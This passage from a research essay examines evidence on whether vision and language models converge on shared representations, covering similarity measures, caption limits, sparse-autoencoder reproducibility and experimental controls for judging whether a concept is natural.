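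The measure alone can't explain the collapse, because pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. One pair was two sizes of the same language model, which makes agreement easier, but another was DINOv2 and the vision half of CLIP, which were trained differently.

Another feature of the data does lower the score artificially. A caption can fit many pictures, and a picture can have many good captions. When Koepke and colleagues added up to 12 pictures generated from each caption, a picture's nearest neighbours were increasingly other pictures from the same caption, while each caption's neighbours were still captions for something else. The score fell even when they counted any picture belonging to the right caption as a match. They accept that this is a limitation of the test and doesn't show that the models disagree.

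### Whether the models are too weak

If language models disagree with vision models because they lack capacity, stronger language models should agree more. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models on the 1,024 pairs from the original study. They fitted a straight line to the original models' scores and checked whether it predicted the scores of newer, stronger models.

The answer depended on the measure of strength. On two tests close to ordinary text prediction, the line had some predictive value, with R² of 0.30 and 0.49. On four tests of reasoning and knowledge, R² was between −1.75 and −0.58. A negative R² means the line predicted worse than guessing the newer models' average score for each of them. Agreement seemed to have levelled off with all four sizes of DINOv2.

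Poor captions explain part of this. Many Wikipedia captions are short and say little about what the picture looks like, so a better language model has little more to extract from them. Herbst and colleagues compared 21 language models with DINOv3. With Wikipedia captions, the models' agreement with DINOv3 had a correlation of 0.46 with their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The correlation was 0.66 with detailed human-written descriptions, and 0.59 when those descriptions were shortened to about a tenth of their length. Whether a caption describes the picture therefore seems to matter more than how long it is. Agreement didn't correlate significantly with scores on a test of school mathematics, which has little to do with how things look.

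This doesn't contradict the collapse in large collections, since Herbst and colleagues also used 1,024 pairs at a time. In Koepke and colleagues' collection of a million items, stronger language models agreed more with DINOv2 when k was 10,000 (1% of the total), but not when k was 10. More capable models seem to agree more about broad categories but not about details.

Lack of capacity is a better explanation when the vision model is small. Gröger and colleagues compared language models with four sizes of a video model. Agreement rose with the language model's ability for the two larger sizes but not for the two smaller ones. Koepke and colleagues have not yet scaled up vision and language models together, so weak vision models could still explain some of the levelling off.

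A small language model can agree with a vision model more closely than a much larger one does. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) trained a text model with 109 million parameters that scored 0.184 on the Wikipedia pairs. Qwen2.5-72B, which is about 660 times larger, scored 0.154.

The small model was trained on a different objective, which was to give similar vectors to two texts about the same scene while keeping its vectors spread out. Two descriptions of a scene share little except the scene, so representing the choice of words doesn't help the model meet this objective. A model that predicts the next word has to represent wording and style, which pictures don't show. Balestriero and LeCun proved that, under idealised conditions, a learner trained on pictures and one trained on text with this kind of objective end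 up with the same representation up to a rotation. The proof requires that the two learners' training pairs link the same states of the world and that each observation determines the state it came from, but a short caption can fit many states.

They also trained models to predict the next word of the same texts. Those models needed 900 million training samples to score 0.111, while models trained on matched texts scored 0.109 with 21.6 million. This is strong evidence that a language model's training limits its agreement with vision models more than its size does. But the matching also identifies which texts describe the same scene, so the experiment changed the information available to the model as well as its objective.

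### What captions leave out

Efros told Quanta Magazine that the Wikipedia pictures and captions contain very similar information by design, unlike most of what we see. If missing information is the problem, longer captions should help. Huh and colleagues found that they did, and Koepke and colleagues tested how far the improvement goes.

The comparison used photographs from ImageNet with captions of up to 500 words, written by Google's Gemini. Agreement between vision and language models rose with caption length but levelled off at between 100 and 250 words. Comparing vision models with each other gave an estimate of how much agreement was achievable. Agreement between vision and language models was 83–92% of that level when measured with CKA, but only 51–58% when measured with RSA.

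This pattern suggests that vision and language models share their strongest directions, which dominate CKA, and differ on weaker ones. Koepke and colleagues checked this by keeping only the strongest few directions in each model. RSA between the vision and language models peaked at 0.75 with three directions and fell to 0.55 as they added the rest. The weaker directions aren't just noise, because adding them didn't reduce agreement between models of the same kind.

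They conclude that the models agree about categories but arrange the details within them differently. Some of their figures fit this conclusion less well. Among photographs of the same category, vision and language models reached 77–85% of the agreement between vision models, compared with 51–58% across all photographs. When they averaged each category into a single point, RSA was 0.79, or 84% of the score for the least similar pair of vision models. So relative to the agreement between vision models, agreement about details was not clearly worse than agreement about categories.

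The stall in agreement shows that longer captions of the same general kind won't close the gap, but it doesn't prove that the captions contained all the relevant information. Going from 250 to 500 words may add little about the exact angle of a car or the texture of its paint. The usual way of reading the language model averages its activations over the whole caption, which could also lose some details.

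### What a single reading doesn't show

A single reading of a short caption can also fail to bring out what a language model has learned. In *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025) let text-only models continue each caption before measuring their activations. The three argue that the original study, which Isola and Cheung had worked on, used a method that underestimates how much the two kinds of model have in common.

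Continuing the caption for 128 tokens (words or word fragments) brought the language models closer to DINOv2. Asking Qwen3-32B to imagine seeing the scene brought it closer still, while asking it to imagine hearing the scene brought it closer to a model trained on sound. For a caption that read only "Nasi goreng Pattaya", the model wrote about the dish's origin when it was not asked to imagine seeing it, and the caption's nearest neighbours included a Sri Lankan lizard and a cultural centre in South Korea. With the request, the model described fried rice, an omelette and toppings, and the nearest neighbours were other dishes.

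Wang and colleagues tested whether the added text raised the score just by containing visual words. Attaching ten random visual words to each caption lowered agreement, and so did rewriting the model's text without words about the senses. The descriptions therefore helped because they suited the scene. The model had no picture, so the details must have come from what it had learned from text.

This is good evidence that some of the original disagreement was a failure of elicitation. Elicitation probably isn't the whole explanation, because a model can't reliably predict details that vary from one picture to another. It may predict what nasi goreng usually looks like, but not that a particular plate has a chip in its rim. Wang and colleagues used about 1,000 pairs at a time, so they didn't test whether prompting a model to imagine the scene improves agreement about very close neighbours.

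### Shared neighbours, different distances

Gröger and colleagues contrasted local agreement with global disagreement, but their measures also differed in how they used similarity. Mutual nearest neighbours depends on which items are close, while CKA depends on the sizes of similarities. In September 2026, You and colleagues separated this difference from the one between local and global, using the same 204 pairs of models.

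For a global measure, they joined all 1,024 items in each model into a single network with the shortest possible total length. They then counted how many of the 1,023 links the two models' networks shared, ignoring the links' lengths. After calibration, this score also rose with model capacity, and its rank correlation with the nearest-neighbour score was 0.968.

They then required distances to agree as well. If a shared link has length d₁ in one model and d₂ in the other, after rescaling, it counts as

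exp(−|log(d₁/d₂)| / τ)

instead of 1. A smaller τ makes the test stricter.

| τ | Value of a shared link if its lengths differ by 10% | Nearest-neighbour score remaining | Network score remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 86% | 83% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39% | 35% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 6% | 6% |

Scores have to fall as the test gets stricter, so the table doesn't by itself show that distances fail to converge. The rise in scores with capacity also flattened at both scales, which is better evidence. Agreement on which items belong together increased with model strength, but agreement on how far apart the items are increased much less clearly. You et al. found the same pattern in 143 pairs of video and language models.

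Their evidence that convergence is global is weaker. The shortest network always links each item to its single nearest neighbour, and these make up at least half of its links. The network score is therefore partly another measure of close neighbours, which helps explain the correlation of 0.968. The score also covers only 1,024 items, so it can't be used to answer the objection that nearest neighbours in such a small set are not very close.

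Models that encode the same content differently could produce this pattern. In Bangachev and colleagues' account, models represent the same attributes at different strengths. They proved that if a model has little noise and its attributes interfere little with one another, items that share enough attributes will be close together whatever the strengths. In two such models, an item would have largely the same neighbours, but its distances to them could differ. If pose is strong in one model and make is strong in the other, the item's very closest neighbours could also differ, even though both models represent pose and make.

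Interventions give more direct evidence of shared content. For each word, Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, found the direction in a model's activations that most increases its tendency to output that word. They fitted a rotation that maps these directions in Llama 3.1 8B, which had learned only from text, onto those in Qwen3-VL-2B, which can also process images. They fitted it on 1,446 words, excluding the words to be tested. They then subtracted Llama's direction for "dog" from its direction for "elephant", rotated the result, and added it to Qwen's representation of a photograph of a dog. Qwen then answered that the photograph showed an elephant.

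Qwen had learned from pictures and text together, so Murphy and Brostow also tested 19 image classifiers trained without any text. A rotated direction from a language model raised the score of the matching category above almost all the others, even for categories left out when fitting the rotation. The method also worked in reverse. People had supplied the 1,000 categories, but the labels contained no information about which categories resemble each other. The classifiers must have learned these resemblances from the pictures, and they matched the language model's closely enough for a rotation to work. This is convincing evidence of shared content at the level of "dog" and "elephant", though it doesn't extend to differences between one dog and another.

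### What the remaining difference can show

The disagreement about very close neighbours is the hardest to dismiss, because it persists with larger language models and pairs of models of the same kind do much better on the same test. Missing information and differences in how strongly the models represent the same attributes remain plausible causes, and probably both contribute. Some of the fine distinctions may also be unnatural.

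Before Koepke and colleagues published their results, Isola told Quanta Magazine that cases where models converge are more compelling than cases where they may not. But agreement is strong evidence that a concept is natural only if learners seldom share unnatural concepts. These models could easily share human habits of classification, because they were trained on pictures people took and captions people wrote.

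The fine-grained disagreement is limited evidence against a concept because it doesn't show that either learner lacks the concept. The neighbour scores, CKA and RSA compare only how models arrange items. A language model that places two cars close together because they are the same make may still represent their poses if the captions mention pose.

Even if a language model had no representation of pose, that wouldn't show that pose is unnatural. You can work out which way a parked car faces from either of two photographs taken from known positions, but not from a caption that says only "a red Volvo". A natural latent has to be redundant across the observations, so the car's direction can't be one for a photograph and that caption, even though it is redundant across the two photographs.

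Models of the same kind also agree closely about fine details. Koepke and colleagues compared six language models on captions for photographs of the same category and found RSA scores between 0.94 and 0.98. We wouldn't expect such close agreement if each model had formed its own fine distinctions. The distinctions could reflect structure in the world that can be learned from text but not from pictures, or conventions in how captions are written. We can't determine which by comparing language models with vision models, because either would produce the same disagreement.

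## Experiments that tell the explanations apart

Trained vision and language models differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell why they disagree. Researchers can learn more by retraining the models or changing how they compare them, because the six explanations predict different effects of these changes.

### Six manipulations

Suppose a comparison finds a concept in one learner but not in another. The comparison has three parts: a readout gets information about the concept out of each learner, a translator puts the results into a common form, and a measure scores the match. Researchers can change any of these parts, or they can retrain the learners:

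- Add a sensor that carries information about the concept.
- Enlarge the learners, with more units, data and training but the same sensors.
- Train both learners on the same new, broad objective, which doesn't name the concept.
- Train a better readout, for example on another layer or with more examples, but of the same type as before.
- Allow a richer translator, such as a nonlinear one instead of a linear one.
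- Change the measure.

The table shows what should happen to the disagreement if each explanation were the only true one. A dagger marks a cell where the disagreement could shrink, but could also shrink under another explanation in the same column.

| Explanation | Add a sensor | Enlarge the learners | Change the objective | Better readout | Richer translator | Change the measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
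| Concept not natural | Stays | Stays | May shrink † | May shrink † | May shrink † | Stays |
| Observations don't single it out | Shrinks | Stays | Stays | Stays | May shrink † | Stays |
| Lack of capacity | May shrink † | Shrinks | May shrink † | Stays | May shrink † | Stays |
| Failed elicitation | Stays | Stays | Stays | Shrinks | Stays | Stays |
| Equivalent encodings | Stays | May shrink † | May shrink † | Stays | Shrinks | May shrink † |
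| Faulty measure | Stays | May shrink † | Stays | Stays | Stays | Shrinks |

Entries are marked with a dagger for several reasons. A new sensor can help a learner that only lacked capacity. Wider networks tend to have more similar encodings and higher CKA scores. Readouts and rich translators can learn a concept that the learner never formed. Learners with the same objective may also draw the same arbitrary boundary.

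A second manipulation can often resolve the ambiguity. For example, if a new measure removes the disagreement, researchers can return to the old measure and use a richer translator to see whether the encodings differed.

If a concept is unnatural, no manipulation is sure to shrink the disagreement between learners. The table can therefore support unnaturalness only by ruling out the other explanations, and direct evidence for it has to come from other tests.

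It makes sense to do the cheapest checks first:

1. Repeat the method on a single learner to see how much disagreement it reports when there is none.
2. Plant a concept in a learner and check that the method finds it.
3. Change the measure, the readout and the translator, one at a time.
4. Retrain the learners with one change at a time.
5. Retrain them with several changes at once.

### The noise floor

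The noise floor is the disagreement a method measures between a learner and itself. It can be surprisingly high for sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to break a network's activations into a long list of features.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two sparse autoencoders, each with about 32,000 features, on the same layer of a small language model, Pythia 160M. The two were trained on the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting points. Paulo and Belrose paired the features as well as they could and counted a pair as shared if its directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the features were shared. For autoencoders with about 131,000 features, trained on the larger Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared.

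These differences can't be disagreements between learners, because each case had only one learner. If the same method matched 35% of the features of two different networks, the researchers would have to explain the gap of 7 percentage points between 35% and 42%, rather than the 65% of features without a match.

More runs reduced the share of unmatched features, but with nine autoencoders, about 35% of the features in any one of them still appeared in none of the others. Overlap increased with longer training and decreased with larger autoencoders. Many of the unmatched features were easy to interpret, including one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. So a feature that makes sense to people may still not reappear when someone repeats the analysis.

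In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) studied where this variation comes from. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and checked how often each feature of one autoencoder reappeared in the other 95. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of them. Roughly half of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other autoencoders, while about 10% of the features reappeared in at most 5% of them. With much more training, the share of features that rarely reappeared levelled off at about 8%.

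Individual rare features seldom reappeared, but together they occupied much the same region of the activation space in every run, so they were not just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with 100 planted features in a space of 32 dimensions. They gave 80 features unrestricted directions and put the other 20 in a single plane. The 80 reappeared in nearly every run, while the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because the autoencoders found the plane but divided it up differently from run to run. Comparing whole regions should therefore give a lower noise floor than comparing single features.

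They also trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights. Very few features were stable across runs, yet automatic descriptions of the features could still score well, so anyone who checked only the descriptions would have missed the failure.

### Planting a concept

If a method misses the same concept every time, repeating it won't reveal the error. To detect the error, researchers need a positive control, a case in which they know the concept is present.

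In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) planted 3,200 features in artificial activations with 100 dimensions. About 20 features were active at a time, and some were much more common than others. They tested four types of sparse autoencoder and gave each the correct number of features to look for. All four reconstructed about 71% of the variation in the activations, which would normally seem reasonable. However, three recovered only 7–9% of the planted features, and the best, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all of the recovered features were among the most common.

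When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of the 3,200 features, while BatchTopK, a close relative, recovered only 3. The detection rate therefore depends heavily on both the method and the concept, and a planted concept should be about as common as the disputed one.

A negative control, in which the concept is known to be absent, gives the rate of false alarms. The shortcut test by Klabunde and colleagues had both a positive and a negative control, because the planted feature always indicated the correct label for one group of networks and was random for another.

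*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows how a common method can fail a negative control. The researchers fitted linear maps between the representations of language models and accepted a map if either its predictions or the models' CKA passed a threshold. They then spoiled some of the maps, for example by rotating them at random. The rotated maps predicted worse than a constant guess, but CKA stayed the same because its formula doesn't include the map. The method accepted 12 of 20 spoiled maps. The researchers then changed one model's activations, used the map to apply the change to the other model, and compared the effects on the two models' outputs. This test rejected all 20 spoiled maps and accepted the real map in all four cases.

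A method can reject every negative control and still give wrong positive results. In another experiment from the same paper, a test labelled features by the words on which they were most active, and it rejected all 16 meaningless features. The researchers then removed 405 of the features it had accepted, one at a time. Removal harmed the model's predictions of the labelled word more than its other predictions in only 45% of cases, compared with 0.5% for matched control features, so the labels did carry information. Some of the other 55% of labels may also have been correct, since the model may have had a second copy of the removed information.

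### What a miss is worth

The two controls determine how much a negative result should change our minds. Suppose a method finds a concept that is present with probability d, and reports an absent one with probability f. If the method finds nothing, the odds that the concept is present are multiplied by

(1 − d) / (1 − f).

With d = 0.9 and f = 0.05, this is 0.1/0.95, or about 0.11. With d = 0.5, it is about 0.53. The table assumes a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% prior probability that the concept is present. The last two rows use the detection rates from Korznikov and colleagues' harder test.

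| Detection rate | Odds multiplied by | Probability that the concept is present after a miss |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.11 | 30% |
| 50% | 0.53 | 68% |
| 43% | 0.60 | 71% |
| 8% | 0.97 | 79% |

A miss by a method with an 8% detection rate is almost no evidence that a concept is absent. A method with a 50% detection rate and a 5% false positive rate is more informative when it finds something than when it doesn't, because a hit multiplies the odds that the concept is there by 0.5/0.05, or 10. The probe that Michael and colleagues used on ELMo and BERT, which had to invent its own groups, is a method of this kind. If it finds a familiar category without being told about it, that is strong evidence that the category is there, but it may easily miss one that is.

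Researchers also estimate the detection rate from a limited number of trials. If a method finds 18 of 20 planted concepts, the true rate could plausibly be between about 70% and 97%. At 70%, a miss would multiply the odds by 0.32, instead of 0.11 at the observed rate of 90%.

Even a reliable miss shows only that the learner lacks the concept. To find out why, researchers have to change the learner.

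### Changing one factor at a time

Several studies have tried to separate the effects of objective, data and architecture on vision models. They compared whole representations, but the same designs would work for a single disputed concept.

*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik et al., 2024) compared 64 vision models on 23 sets of images to test whether pairs of models that were relatively similar on one set were also relatively similar on another. The average correlation of the pairs' similarities between sets was 0.76. The training objective influenced this consistency most, while architecture and size mattered less.

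Ciernik and colleagues used existing models, so they could not vary the training objective independently of the data, a limitation they acknowledge. Only models trained on pictures with text had used the largest datasets, and every model trained on the large ImageNet-21K collection had learned from labels. Their result is good evidence against a large role for architecture, but it doesn't cleanly separate the effect of the objective from that of the data.

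In *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*, Mahner, Roth and colleagues (2026) chose groups of models that differed mainly in one respect. They described each of 162 models by 50 dimensions, such as one with high values for pictures of animals, and scored how reliably each dimension recurred in the other models. The highest score was 0.54. Repeating the analysis on the same model gave a median score of 0.84, so even perfect agreement between models would probably not have scored much above 0.84.

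| What varied | What stayed about the same | Models | Effect on recurrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Task and images | 64 | 7% of the variation, not significant |
| Visual task, such as recognising objects or removing noise | Architecture and images | 23 | 60% of the variation, significant |
| Use of captions in training | Type of architecture and images | 9 | 38% of the variation, not significant |
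| Method of learning without labels | Architecture and images | 10 | 1.8 standard deviations, not significant |
| Small or large ImageNet collection | Type of architecture | 12 | 0.2 standard deviations, not significant |

Mahner and colleagues conclude that no single design choice explains why dimensions recur, which seems right because recurring dimensions appeared in models of many designs. But objectives may still matter. The only significant effect in the table came from changing the task, and two other changes of objective had large but non-significant estimated effects in groups of nine and ten models. Like a miss by an insensitive method, a non-significant result in such a small group is weak evidence of absence.

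In *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation*, Conwell, Prince and colleagues studied how well 224 models predicted human brain activity. The training images had the largest effect, while models that differed only in architecture or only in objective did about equally well. Architecture had little influence in all three studies, but the relative importance of objective and data depended on what the researchers measured.

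Comparing how well models predict brain activity may be a poor way to detect differences in their concepts. Conwell and colleagues found that models with clearly different representations could predict brain activity equally well. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, found that reducing each network to fewer than ten of its most widely shared dimensions had little effect on its similarity to the brain. A network could therefore gain or lose many other concepts without much change in that similarity.

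### Changing several factors together

Changing one factor at a time can miss causes that work together. Suppose a learner needs both a second sensor and more units to form a concept:

| | Old sensor | Both sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Small learner | Disagreement | Disagreement |
| Large learner | Disagreement | Agreement |

Adding only the sensor or only the units changes nothing, so a researcher who tried each change separately would rule out both causes and might wrongly conclude that the concept was unnatural.

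In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) trained versions of a vision model, DINOv3, from scratch instead of relying on existing models. They varied the model's size, the amount of training and the type of image (everyday photographs, satellite images or pictures of cells). All three affected the model's similarity to the human brain, both separately and in combination. For example, the average correlation with brain activity rose from 0.096 for a model with 21 million parameters to 0.107 for one with 1.1 billion, and the gain was greatest in higher-level brain areas.

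This design is much better than comparing finished models. But Raugel and colleagues compared the three types of image only in models with 300 million parameters, so we can't tell whether a much larger model would depend more or less on the type of image.

Testing every combination of the six manipulations would take 2⁶ = 64 conditions. But only three require new learners, so researchers would need eight versions of each learner. With five random starting points per version, they would have 40 networks per learner and could analyse each network in eight ways.

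Researchers can save work by first making all the improvements at once, while keeping the difference between the learners that they want to study, such as architecture. If the disagreement remains, they have little reason to test the improvements separately. If it disappears, they can remove the improvements one at a time to see which ones mattered.

### Direct evidence that a concept is not natural

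Ruling out five explanations establishes the sixth only if the list is complete and every check worked. Better evidence would be a result we would expect if the concept were unnatural, but not if any of the other explanations were true.

One approach is to test the concept for mediation and redundancy in the data, without comparing learners. For a concept Z and two parts of the observations, X₁ and X₂, the redundancy errors H(Z | X₁) and H(Z | X₂) measure how much uncertainty about Z remains when only X₁ or only X₂ is known. The mediation error I(X₁; X₂ | Z) measures how much information the two parts still share once Z is known.

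To estimate the redundancy errors, researchers can train a model to predict Z from each part of the observations alone. Good predictions show that Z is nearly redundant, but poor ones may only mean that the model is too weak. To estimate the mediation error, they can train one model to predict X₂ from Z and another to predict it from Z and X₁. If the first model has had enough training and the second still does clearly better, Z doesn't mediate. A failure of mediation is therefore easier to establish than a failure of redundancy. Researchers should try several ways of dividing the observations.

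Both conditions are necessary, because a constant passes any test of redundancy. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* demonstrates a similar problem with summaries of physical systems. A summary passes a standard test if it can be used to predict its own future values. A summary that is always zero passed in 124 of 129 chaotic systems, but it failed in all 129 once the researchers also required summaries to preserve information about the original system.

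Researchers can also look for equally good solutions that divide a continuum in different places. They could train 50 learners and record where each one draws the line between "warm" and "cold". If the lines are spread over a wide range of temperatures and the learners perform equally well, nothing in the task favours one line over another. To check this, they can make each learner use another's line and see whether its performance drops. They should also check that some actual cases fall between the lines, because if none did, that gap would be evidence that the distinction is natural.

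A third sign is a disagreement that persists as capacity grows. Suppose two learners disagree on 20% of cases, and the disagreement falls to 14%, 11% and then 9.5% as researchers quadruple the learners' size three times. Each fall is half the one before, so if the pattern continues, the disagreement will level off at 8%. A noise floor of 8% would explain all of this remaining disagreement, but a floor of 2% would leave 6 percentage points unexplained. Learners whose observations are ambiguous can also keep disagreeing at any size, so this sign is useful mainly in combination with the other two.

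### A test world with known answers

Before trusting the whole procedure, researchers should try it where they know the cause of every disagreement. Synthetic data already exist for part of this test. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) provides artificial activations with 16,384 known features, 10,880 of them arranged in hierarchies. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses it to check whether popular quality scores reflect the recovery of true features. But *SynthSAEBench* simulates only activations, with no separate sensors, so it can't be used to test whether a method recognises natural concepts.

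A simple world could include both a natural and an unnatural concept. Each scene has two hidden quantities. T is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and S is spread evenly from −1 to 1. Two sensors each take 100 readings of T and 100 readings of S. Every reading has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, so the average of 100 readings is accurate to about 0.1.

T is very nearly a natural latent between the two sets of T readings. The average of either set almost always reveals T, and nothing else connects the two sets. S is also approximately natural, but the concept "S is above 0" is not, because it doesn't mediate. Among scenes with S above 0, the two sensors' averages still have a correlation of about 0.89. The concept is close to redundant, though, since one sensor's average is on the wrong side of 0 in only about 4% of scenes.

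To create a disagreement about an unnatural concept, researchers can reward one learner for flagging scenes with S above −0.3 and another for flagging scenes with S above 0.3. The learners will disagree on about 30% of scenes, however large they are. The researchers can then create disagreements about T, each with a different cause:

- Observations: remove the T readings from one learner's sensors.
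- Capacity: give one learner a single hidden unit and sensors that double S, so that it keeps S and drops T.
- Elicitation: let one learner report only S.
- Encoding: convert one learner's activations into a nonlinear code that loses nothing.
- Measure: reduce T to a tenth of its strength in one learner, so that CKA overlooks it.

Someone who doesn't know the causes should then apply the procedure to, say, 50 pairs of learners for each of the six explanations. Suppose it reports an unnatural concept in 45 of the 50 pairs where that is the cause, and in 10 of the other 250. Its detection rate is then 90% and its false-alarm rate is 4%, so this result multiplies the odds that a concept is unnatural by 22.5, at least in worlds like this one. The researchers should also include pairs with two causes at once, since the procedure is most likely to get these wrong.

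### Limits

Planted concepts are probably easier to find than real ones. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) finds that sparse autoencoders generally recover all the planted features only if very few are active at a time. *Representation Biases* reports that networks represent simple and common features more strongly than complex or rare ones. If a method finds 90% of planted concepts but only 50% of real ones, a miss should multiply the odds that the concept is present by 0.53. A researcher who instead uses 0.11, the figure based on planted concepts, will be far too confident that the concept is absent. Planting concepts of varying difficulty would help, but researchers would still have to judge how difficult the disputed concept is.

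Interacting causes are also hard to rule out completely. Testing all 64 combinations of the six manipulations covers only two settings of each, so researchers might double a learner's units when it needs four times as many. The learner might also need something outside the six manipulations, such as the ability to act on its environment.

A concept can also be natural but beyond any feasible learner. Suppose someone encrypts a long message twice, with two short keys chosen independently. Each encrypted copy determines the message in principle, because only one key would turn it into sensible text. Once the message is known, either copy gives no information about the other. The message is therefore a natural latent between the two copies, but if the encryption is good, no practical learner will find it. Adding units would not help. The direct test of redundancy would fail too, because the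 models that predict the message from one copy would also have to break the encryption, so only someone with a key could tell that the concept was there.
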